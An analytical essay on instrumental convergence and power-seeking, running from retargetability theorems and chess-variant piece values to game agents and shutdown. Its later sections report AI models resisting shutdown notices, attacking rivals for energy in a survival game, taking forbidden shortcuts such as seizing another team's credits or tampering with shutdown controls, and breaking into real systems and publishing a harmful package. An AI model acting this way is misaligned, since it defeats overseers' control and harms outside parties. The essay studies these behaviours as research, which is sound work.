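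Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker ends up in set X when its parameter is θ. For an agent that maximises utility, θ is the list of utilities it gives to the outcomes. The *orbit* of a list is the set of all its rearrangements. For example, the list (10, 5, 0) has six rearrangements in its orbit.

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
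| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six lists lead the agent to death and four lead it to survival. Survival is more common because each list that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the agent go for the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent go for the apple.

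Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging its parameter can redirect it in this way. Suppose there are n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions for every θ that makes A likelier than B:

1. Each φᵢ·θ makes B likelier than A.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is a parameter the decision-maker could have.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

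Then, in every orbit,

(number of parameters that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

To prove this, suppose k parameters in the orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k parameters that favour B, all different because a rearrangement can always be undone. Applying φ₂ gives another k, and the third condition ensures that none of these has already appeared. All n rearrangements together give nk parameters that favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in the orbit favour B or are neutral. In Pac-Man, n is 2, so the fraction is at least 2/3. If one route led to 500 times as many outcomes as another, the fraction would be at least 500/501.

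"Power" has a modest meaning here. Pac-Man has more of it while it is alive because a dead Pac-Man can't do anything.

### Choosing at random

Nothing in the proof requires the agent to maximise utility. Consider an agent that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. When death is worth 0, only the two fruits are good enough, so the agent certainly survives. This happens in two of the six cases. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are good enough, so each has a 50% chance. Survival is likelier in two cases, tied in four and never less likely. (The paper's caption says that two thirds of the cases strictly favour survival under this rule, but its own figures show one third. The theorem holds anyway, since no case favours death.)

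The table compares this agent with four others. The last column averages the chance of survival over the six cases.

| How the agent chooses | Survival likelier | Tied | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
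| Always death ("stubborn") | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first four have the same average because they distinguish outcomes only by utility. Over all six arrangements, they therefore choose each outcome a third of the time, and since two of the three outcomes are survival, they choose survival two thirds of the time. Maximising makes survival depend on the utilities but doesn't make it more common on average.

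The theorem also covers quantilizers and a simple kind of random search, in which an agent draws several outcomes at random and takes the best. The parameter need not be a utility. It could be the setting of a dial, numbered from 1 to 6, on a machine that sends Pac-Man to its death at 1 and keeps it alive at the other five settings.

The stubborn agent is the only one in the table without the tendency, because changing its parameter can't redirect it. Convergence therefore depends on which outcomes a process can be redirected between, and randomness alone doesn't remove it.

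Choosing an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. Most possible Go programs are like the driver who turns the wheel at random. A program drawn from a constrained set is more like the driver with a random destination, because the test specifies the outcome it has to reach. If the test is to end up with the cherry, or with the apple, every program that passes avoids the ghost, however randomly we pick one. Changing the test changes the outcome that the drawn program reaches, just as changing the utilities changes the outcome that a maximiser reaches. The random-draw view therefore gives no reason to expect less convergence on means that the test requires.

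### What training can be redirected towards

Like the post's author, Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the training process from what it produces, but they draw a different conclusion. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. If changing the reward changes where trained policies end up, then most rewards in an orbit will tend to produce policies that head for the larger set of outcomes, whether or not those policies contain a utility function.

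Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the score, the items and the room itself can all vary. An agent that picks the best final screen will therefore leave the first room under most arrangements of the rewards.

Real training methods may not be able to do this. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the room, so no choice of rewards for items could make it go elsewhere. A method that explored three more rooms could also find a sword. If it produced a policy that stayed in the room for the key, retraining with the rewards for the key and the sword swapped would produce one that left. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are often better because people can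 redirect them towards more outcomes.

It also matters whether the rewards attach to actions or outcomes. The player has five actions at the start. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. Most ways of rearranging rewards among the actions favour one of the four fatal ones, but most ways of rearranging them among the final outcomes favour the ladder, because many more outcomes lie beyond it. The same counting method gives opposite predictions, so we have to know what the training process is sensitive to before we can use the method.

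In Go, we would vary the win condition. After the opponent passes, a second pass ends the game in one possible final position, while playing on can lead to many. If we assigned values to final positions at random, most assignments would favour playing on, at least against an opponent whose play didn't change. But under the ordinary rules, a player who is ahead can pass and win. Those rules are only one of the possible assignments, and the theorem doesn't predict what a player will do under any particular one.

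### Piece values under different rules

Chess offers more direct evidence. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, using the same settings each time. Each trained model then played 10,000 fast games against itself, and they estimated how much each type of piece contributed to winning.

Their method was to predict the result of a game from the material on the board. For each position, they took the difference d between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, together with a constant. They chose the weights w that minimised the average of

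(z − tanh(w · d))²

where z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the values below.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
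| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In all ten versions, including the four not shown, a queen is worth more than a rook, a rook more than a bishop and a bishop more than a knight. Material is therefore a good candidate for a means that is useful in many versions of chess. Values are measured in pawns, so the lower numbers in the last two rows mainly reflect stronger pawns. When pawns can move sideways, a knight or bishop is worth only about two of them, and AlphaZero often makes that trade. This suggests that mobility matters too, because a piece becomes more valuable when it can do more.

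Other engines give similar results. The blog post *Finding the value of pieces* applies nearly the same method to games played by Fairy-Stockfish, a strong engine for chess variants. A queen is worth 9.8 pawns in ordinary chess but 3.9 in crazyhouse, where players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. It is worth 5.6 in atomic chess, where each capture causes an explosion. The values change a lot between variants, but all of them stay positive.

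Some of AlphaZero's play also resembles keeping options open. In a chess variant that forbids castling for the first ten moves, it tends to choose slow, closed positions that let it castle later. In another, pawns can move back a square, and AlphaZero can push them forward earlier because it can still bring them back to cover weak squares. Both observations fit the idea that a strong player avoids giving up useful options, but they are former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik's interpretations of the games, not measurements.

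Only one of the nine variants changes the win condition, by making stalemate a win instead of a draw. Kramnik found that this had little effect except in certain endgames, because the defender can nearly always avoid stalemate. The trained networks' opening choices also differed very little, by about 2.5 nats on one measure over each player's first ten moves, compared with 13 for removing castling and 24 for letting pawns move sideways. Some of that difference may be chance, since McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's openings can vary greatly between training runs under the same rules.

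This is useful evidence that a small change of goal leaves the means mostly unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about "most" goals, because the researchers deliberately chose variants close to ordinary chess.

The values also come from correlations, and a player who is already winning will often have more pieces because it is winning. A chess programmer quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* ran into this problem in 2002. The program kept raising mobility to "ridiculous values" because losing players had little of it, although they were usually losing because they were missing a piece. McGrath and colleagues' study of ordinary chess partly avoids the problem, since it measured how material relates to AlphaZero's own assessment of a position rather than to the final result. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of Go, where liberties would be an obvious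 candidate for a shared means.

### When the aim is to lose pieces

A more drastic change of goal can make material a disadvantage. In antichess, a player wins by losing every piece or by having no legal move. The king can be captured like any other piece. Lichess' *Antichess* explains that captures are compulsory, so a player can force the opponent to take pieces.

In 2008, Droste and Fürnkranz used self-play to learn piece values for crazyhouse, atomic chess and suicide chess, which is much like antichess. They found values quite different from those of ordinary chess. Good antichess takes more than racing to give pieces away, which cFlour, in *Strategies in Antichess*, describes as the beginner's strategy and blames on the wording of the rules. A mobile piece controls much of the board, but the opponent can force it to make one capture after another.

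Antichess penalises holding material, because a player wins by losing all their pieces. Suppose instead that the moves were those of ordinary chess but the checkmated player won. Extra pieces could still be useful, because a player can use them to force an unwilling opponent to give checkmate, as in the chess problems known as selfmates. Material can therefore serve opposite goals, provided that the goal is not to get rid of it. This fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent gathers resources unless it has a specific reason not to.

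### What random desires imply

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how much convergence follows from rationality when an agent's desires are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible world W a random value D(W) for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Every world has the same average value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others.

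Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. But with three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to come out best. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation

σ · √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. For an act with a certain result, this is σ. For an act that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, it is 0.71σ. Suppose Sia can choose one certain act or either of two such gambles, all leading to different worlds. The certain act is best with a probability of about 37%, and each gamble with about 32%. Its expected utility varies more, so it is more often the highest (and also more often the lowest). Gallow concludes that Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

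A bias towards having more choices later appears when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and can take it or wait, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it waits on the first day. This is the same effect as in Pac-Man, with nine outcomes available by waiting and one by taking the first prize.

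Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping its present desires, because it can then later choose whichever of two outcomes it likes better, rather than have new desires determine the choice. When the values come from the same distribution, the better of two outcomes has a two-thirds chance of beating a third, so Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this bias, but the point hardly matters in an ordinary game of Go, since no legal move changes what the player is trying to do.

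Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. An option that leaves more choices open can even carry a higher risk of death. In one example from Gallow's online draft, the agent, Sia, can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, Sia will probably play.

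A commenter on the draft objected to comparing single plans, because nearly all the *best* plans could begin by improving technology even if any one plan that begins that way is no more likely to win than any one plan that doesn't. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases. If improving technology gives Sia more choices later, more plans will begin with it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter then removed both biases by making the results certain and giving every first action the same number of later choices, and still expected most agents to improve their technology.

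The result depends on whether similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a number line and has ten turns. On each turn it can stay put or move one place. If it spends the first turn putting on boots, each later move covers ten places. Without boots it can finish at any whole number from −10 to 10, and with them at any multiple of ten from −90 to 90.

| How the agent values its final position | Boots better | Equally good | Boots worse |
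|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has an independent random value | 16 of 37 positions | 3 | 18 |
| Closer to a random target from −100 to 100 is better | 170 of 201 targets | 13 | 18 |

The first row counts which reachable position has the highest value, and the second counts targets. When values are independent, the boots are slightly less likely to help, because they make fewer positions reachable. When nearby positions have similar values, the boots help with about 85% of the targets. Gallow's assumption of independence excludes the second case, but most goals people describe, including having more territory in Go, give similar outcomes similar values. I think the commenter was right about this more realistic kind of goal, though the numbers depend on how far away the targets tend to be.

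Gallow has asked critics of this way of assigning probabilities which one they would use instead. This is a fair question, and a participant in the 2018 thread asked much the same thing of the author who spoke of "random programs".

### Whether training gives random goals

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AI systems by rearranging rewards. Thorstad mainly criticises an earlier theorem about optimal policies, but the objections also apply to Turner and Tadepalli's work, which builds on it. One objection is that "most" covers arrangements of the reward that make no difference to an agent's behaviour, because the agent acts on the reward it has, or on its own uncertainty about that reward. The other arrangements matter only if the agent's designers could easily have given it one of them by mistake, and the theorem provides no evidence for that.

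Thorstad illustrates this with someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would favour one of the last three, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to do any of them.

The counts also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If Pac-Man could choose which of the game's four ghosts killed it, we might count four kinds of death against two kinds of fruit, and two thirds of the arrangements would then favour death. Thorstad applies the same idea to shutdown by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. Either the agent sees that these states are much alike, in which case counting them separately was a mistake, or most agents will willingly enter Dreamland and the danger is easy to avoid.

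Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues that reward. They speculate that highly capable agents may develop their own goals, and that different rewards would instil different goals. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond the theorem and needs a separate argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues, more fundamentally, that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the leading accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

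These objections are much weaker inside a board game. A move promotes winning if it raises the probability of winning, the rules fix how to score each final position, and researchers can change those rules and train the system again. Tomašev and colleagues did this for chess without having to decide what a random goal would be. Their players learned to value material under every set of rules they tried. This would not happen under every possible set, because in antichess a player wins by losing all their pieces.

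## Whether a trained game player would seek computing power or resist shutdown

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, that unless its designers are very careful, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off and will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. He reasons that a robot that is off plays no chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own values. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it will want those too, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

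Chess and Go programs have since become far stronger than any human, and none seems to have tried to stop anyone from closing it. This doesn't refute Omohundro, whose definition of an intelligent system covers only systems that try to accomplish a goal by taking whichever actions *in the world* are most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro also expected such systems to modify themselves, removing irrationalities until they behaved like the rational agents of economic theory. AlphaGo Zero doesn't modify itself. A separate training program changes its parameters, and only in ways that lower the loss.

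Omohundro's robot also has a different goal, which is to play chess in general, so it loses something if there are no more games. AlphaGo Zero's training scores each position by the result of a single game. An interrupted game has no result and would presumably be missing from the training data, so the interruption would not count against the network. Nor would switching the machine off after the game. Even a perfect maximiser of the training reward would therefore have no reason to stay on between games.

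### The variant that wants more processors

In the discussion of *Against Instrumental Convergence*, the post's author gave a different reason for expecting no such behaviour from AlphaZero, which runs as follows:

1. During training, a random change produces a version of AlphaZero that tries to obtain more computing power.
2. This version plays against the original.
3. The change doesn't help it to win, because nothing it does in the simulated games brings it more computing power.
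4. It most likely loses, and training discards it. If it wins, it does so by luck.

This describes evolution by mutation and contest, whereas gradient training continually adjusts one network. Even the candidates tested to replace AlphaGo Zero's best player were successive versions of that network. Step 4 would be doubtful even in a contest. A version with a change that neither helps nor hurts its play should win about half its games against the unchanged version. It would lose reliably only if it wasted something it needs for playing Go.

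We can restate the argument for gradient training. Suppose a parameter φ affects only the tendency to seek processors and never changes the network's outputs on any position that comes up in training. The terms of the loss for predicting the winner and matching the search then don't depend on φ at all. Only the penalty on large parameters does, and its gradient is

∂l/∂φ = 2cφ

With AlphaGo Zero's L2 regularisation coefficient c of 0.0001, and assuming a constant step size of 0.01, each step of plain SGD would shrink φ by two parts in a million. About a quarter of it would be left after 700,000 steps. The tendency would fade in this way even if it never caused the program to lose a game.

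Real networks don't keep a separate parameter for each tendency, so training could also change this one by accident. If the parameters behind it also affect play, gradient steps will adjust them in whichever direction improves play, and the tendency may grow or vanish. KataGo acquired its habit of misjudging rings of stones in roughly this way. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to, namely that training gives no reason to expect the tendency but doesn't specifically remove it either.

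### Moves, memory and side effects

The argument also works only if AlphaZero could try to obtain processors. None of the 362 options open to AlphaGo Zero's network refers to a processor, and in training the search runs 1,600 simulations per move whatever the network does. The network would therefore have no way to act on a tendency to seek computing power.

More computing power would be useful to AlphaGo Zero, since the full system is over 2,000 Elo points stronger than the network alone, but it has no way to get any. If the rules let a player give up a turn in exchange for 10,000 extra simulations on the next one, training would presumably teach the network to make this trade whenever it improved the chance of winning. The Sokoban agent that walked in circles to gain time for planning had learned something similar.

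Responsible Intelligent Systems takes the objection to Omohundro further and argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space people defined it for. If so, the program by definition cannot pursue the goal by other means. That seems right about what the program can plan, but a running program also uses memory, time and electricity, whether or not its search space includes them.

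A commenter in a later online discussion described how such an effect might help a tree search without anything in the program representing it. A search tree takes up more memory as it grows. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close a program to free space, and not necessarily the one that caused the shortage. If the tree search keeps running, it has more memory than before and can search further. A network that influences the shape of the tree could learn to favour positions that make the tree grow quickly early in the game, because its evaluations are better afterwards. The network would then have learned to cause other programs to close without having any information that they exist.

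The commenter compared this to a case in evolutionary computing where programs playing a form of noughts and crosses evolved to make the board so large that their opponents crashed. That case is easier to believe, because a crash gave the surviving program a win. In self-play, extra memory would probably help both sides equally. The commenter also conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, which could look like noise in the value estimates.

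AlphaGo Zero's fixed number of simulations makes the story even less likely. Each search adds at most 1,600 positions to the tree. Storing three four-byte numbers for each of 362 moves in each position would take about seven megabytes. Another participant replied that any programmer could prevent the problem by capping the memory, and that theorems about goals wouldn't help anyone notice it. I agree, but this also means that to establish a game program's safety, we have to know how it runs, not just that it has no goals outside the game.

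### Self-preservation in humans

The author's second example of a "random" product of selection was humans, who do try to stay alive. The author called this case more complicated because evolution rewards self-preservation directly. In the author's view, people want to survive for its own sake, not as a means to something else, and only in a narrow way, since they run from a tiger but often neglect distant or unlikely dangers. If self-preservation came from reasoning about goals, more intelligent people should take those dangers much more seriously, and the author suspected that they don't.

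Another participant agreed that the desire came from evolution, but concluded that competing advanced AI systems would face similar selection. A third thought that AI systems without a history of selection would be weakly motivated, since most computers compute without trying to do much in the world.

We can often tell whether a desire is derived from other aims. A derived desire should disappear once those aims no longer need it, and a derived desire for safety should extend to any danger a person understands, however new. People feel afraid at the edge of a cliff even behind thick glass, which suggests that evolution selected for this fear directly. But they also install smoke alarms and take pills for high blood pressure, which evolution never selected anyone to do. As for money, one commenter said that people want it only because it helps them get other things, though the post's author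 suspected that many people collect it for its own sake.

Humans therefore seem to have an inherited wish to survive and a general ability to plan, which they use to find new ways to survive and new things worth collecting. This planning ability is awkward for the random-draw view, because evolution never selected for installing smoke alarms, yet it produced humans who install them. But humans evolved in the physical world, where animals that die have no more offspring, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training had no equivalent of death.

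### Strong search without a wide world

Yudkowsky has argued that the danger of a search process does not depend on its details. If some of a paperclip-making machine's possible outputs would build devices that kill the programmers and thereby lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search will find it, whether it uses gradients, trees or random guesses. On this view, how a program was selected, which the 2018 author emphasises, does not matter once the program is good enough at finding what works.

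This is the best argument against dismissing Omohundro's robot as a quirk of one design. Whether it applies to Go depends on how the search judges success. If a machine chose Go moves by their effects in the physical world, it might find a legal sequence of moves that crashed the opponent's computer, and it would count the crash as a win, much as the evolved noughts-and-crosses programs did. AlphaGo Zero's search instead applies the rules of Go to a simulated board. Crashes never happen in that simulation, so making the search a million times stronger would only improve its Go.

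A strong search can also leave the outside world alone even when its model includes that world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses actions only to raise its reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. If the operator leaves early, every remaining step gives a reward of zero. BoMAI's output can affect the outside world only after the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power there would not raise them.

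Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor. Under a further assumption about how it models the world, they argue that it will probably not seek outside power in the long run. The design is far from practical because it has to consider a vast number of possible worlds, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that strength alone produces power-seeking. AlphaGo Zero's reward has the same form, since it depends on a single game and nothing outside the game can change it.

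### A new choice about shutdown

A sceptic could accept all of this for Go and still worry about an agent that learns in a limited setting and then acts in a wider one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies an agent that has no option to shut down during training but gets one afterwards.

They assume that the agent has learned a goal, represented as a reward for each state of the world. The goal may differ from the one the designers used, but the agent's behaviour in training must have been optimal for it. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. For example, other researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and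 went to the end.

States that never came up in training can have any reward without affecting compatibility. Suppose that the agent is in such a state and can shut down or carry on, and that carrying on never leads back to a state from training. The agent collects the reward for being shut down only once, but it can visit some other states again and again. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, so the value of a state that the agent can revisit is its reward multiplied by

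V = Σ_t γ^(t−1) · P(the agent is in that state at step t)

If the agent arrives on the third step and can then stay, V = γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.5 when γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose goal gives 10 for shutdown, 1 for the state where it can stay, and 0 for any other new state will shut down, because shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 8.1. If we swap the two rewards, the goal fits the training just as well, but shutting down is now worth 1 and carrying on is worth 81, so the agent carries on.

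Every goal that favours shutdown has at least one partner of this kind, so the retargetability theorem applies. If V is above 1 for n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is at least 90%. A more patient agent has a higher γ, which can raise V above 1 for more states.

Like Carlsmith's argument about schemers, this one counts possible goals. It reaches the opposite conclusion to the 2018 post, which counted programs. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax or test the assumptions of a random draw and that the agent has learned a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result replaces the usual idealisation, an agent that is optimal for its reward, with another.

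In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects mainly to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Modern AI systems likewise learn features such as "theft" and "snake" that carry over to new cases.

This objection is strong, because an even draw from all the goals that fit the training has the same flaw as the even draw in Belrose and Pope's parody about addition. But it doesn't show that a system will accept shutdown, because a habit of getting round obstacles can also carry over to new cases. Which habits carry over depends on what the training rewarded. Thorstad agrees that it might be safer to include plenty of experience with shutdown requests in training.

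For AlphaGo Zero the question doesn't arise, because it can neither detect an off switch nor choose one.

### Games that contain an off switch

The 2018 author predicted that if an agent can be switched off during training and earns no reward while off, training "will certainly" produce an agent that resists shutdown. If the agent never faces shutdown in training, it is unlikely to resist. The author added that an agent trained to resist in one scenario would often learn to resist only there, so nobody should expect robust resistance to appear by accident.

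*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent trained on an open-ended game will probably avoid actions that end the game, because it gets no reward afterwards. But in Go the reward comes only at the end, and a player who is ahead gains nothing by delaying it.

Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids. In an example of this kind, a game with two coins lasts two steps, but stepping on a certain square delays the end by three more. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces an agent that steps on the square first, because it can then collect both coins. Training reinforces delaying the end because it is a legal move that leads to more coins, without anyone having to give the agent a wish to survive.

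Cullen and colleagues also found a way to train this out. Their reward encourages an agent to make every possible game length equally likely and to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. They measure the first property with

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length)

which is 1 when an agent chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they end the game early half the time however many coins the longer game offers. Even so, the same kind of training can produce an agent that delays shutdown or one that doesn't care, depending on the reward.

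### Language models and a shutdown notice

Language models that can run commands on a computer are a better test of Omohundro's prediction, because their actions can affect much more than a game board and they are trained on a very wide range of tasks.

Some studies put language models in artificial survival games. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The other four models in the comparison never attacked. These percentages would correspond to five and one out of six trials, so they show that wording can matter a great deal but are a poor measure of how common the behaviour is.

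The best-known shutdown tests come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade. As Thorstad reports, they asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

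Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why the models resist. They applied a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the test.

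| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also didn't resist in any of 500 runs. Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the original instructions failed. Whenever it didn't comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its work. In 89% of those cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Palisade's researchers largely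 agree that the models resist to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. However, they found that clearer instructions didn't work on every model.

In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one participant distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. This participant thought the tests were evidence only of the narrow kind. Another replied that there is no separate general kind, because a convergent goal is one that helps with many tasks, and a model that works this out for one task can work it out for others.

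The second participant is right about what the thesis means. Omohundro's robot protects itself in order to play chess, not because it fears death. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes this behaviour to pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of the situation, not to survival instincts. But the last row of the table supports the first participant. Once the models had finished the problems, they all shut down when told to, as one would expect if their resistance came entirely from the task, whereas a human who has finished working still wants to live.

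Thorstad adds that these tests used one harmless task, and that a single model caused most of the resistance that remained after the models had received clear instructions. Telling a model that it will be shut down also differs from asking it to allow the shutdown. A model might avoid a shutdown it has only been told about but comply when asked, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

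Another possible explanation, unrelated to usefulness, is that language models imitate human writing. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The models may be reproducing patterns in text where people try to save those they care about. If so, language models may also have picked up some of the self-preservation that evolution gave humans. Go programs that learn from self-play don't train on human writing, so they can't acquire it this way.

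### When the shortcut is the only way

In a more recent study, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) directly varied how useful convergent behaviour was. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks to do on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbade. In one task, a model had to keep a service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to submit an analysis before its machine shut down permanently, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls.

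Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table shows how many of those 86 occurred in each condition, out of 210 runs per condition. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Standard | 4 (1.9%) |
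| Someone is monitoring the run | 6 (2.9%) |
| The rules are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| The task is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| The task is critical, with further "existential" framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| The official procedure is blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The shortcut became about nine times as common when it was the only way to finish, and it almost disappeared when it served no purpose. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In most cases where the records supported the label, the model had tried the official procedure first. This is what one would expect from systems that take forbidden steps because the steps help, and it doesn't look like an independent tendency to seek resources or survival.

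The behaviour also varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the same budget procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, reminding the Gemini models of the rules reduced shortcuts under the blocked condition from 13 of 18 runs to four. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users, and they caution that behaviour alone can't confirm the convergence thesis.

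### Tests that reached the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. None of the instructions specified which systems they were allowed to attack.

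In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. To open the account it needed, the model first looked for money to pay for a phone number, then found a free alternative. Omohundro predicted this gathering of resources for a later step, although he expected the chess robot to do it in order to play chess.

The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic no longer takes this at face value. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes two failings: a bias towards whichever interpretation let the model continue the task, and recklessness about the harm it might do in the process.

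The other cases don't look like a drive for power either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real, although in replays from the same point it stopped only about one time in 18. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when the intended target became unreachable, and tried seven more times later. None of these attempts worked, and it went on to break into other systems. A model with a strong drive to keep running is unlikely to have tried eight times to end its own task.

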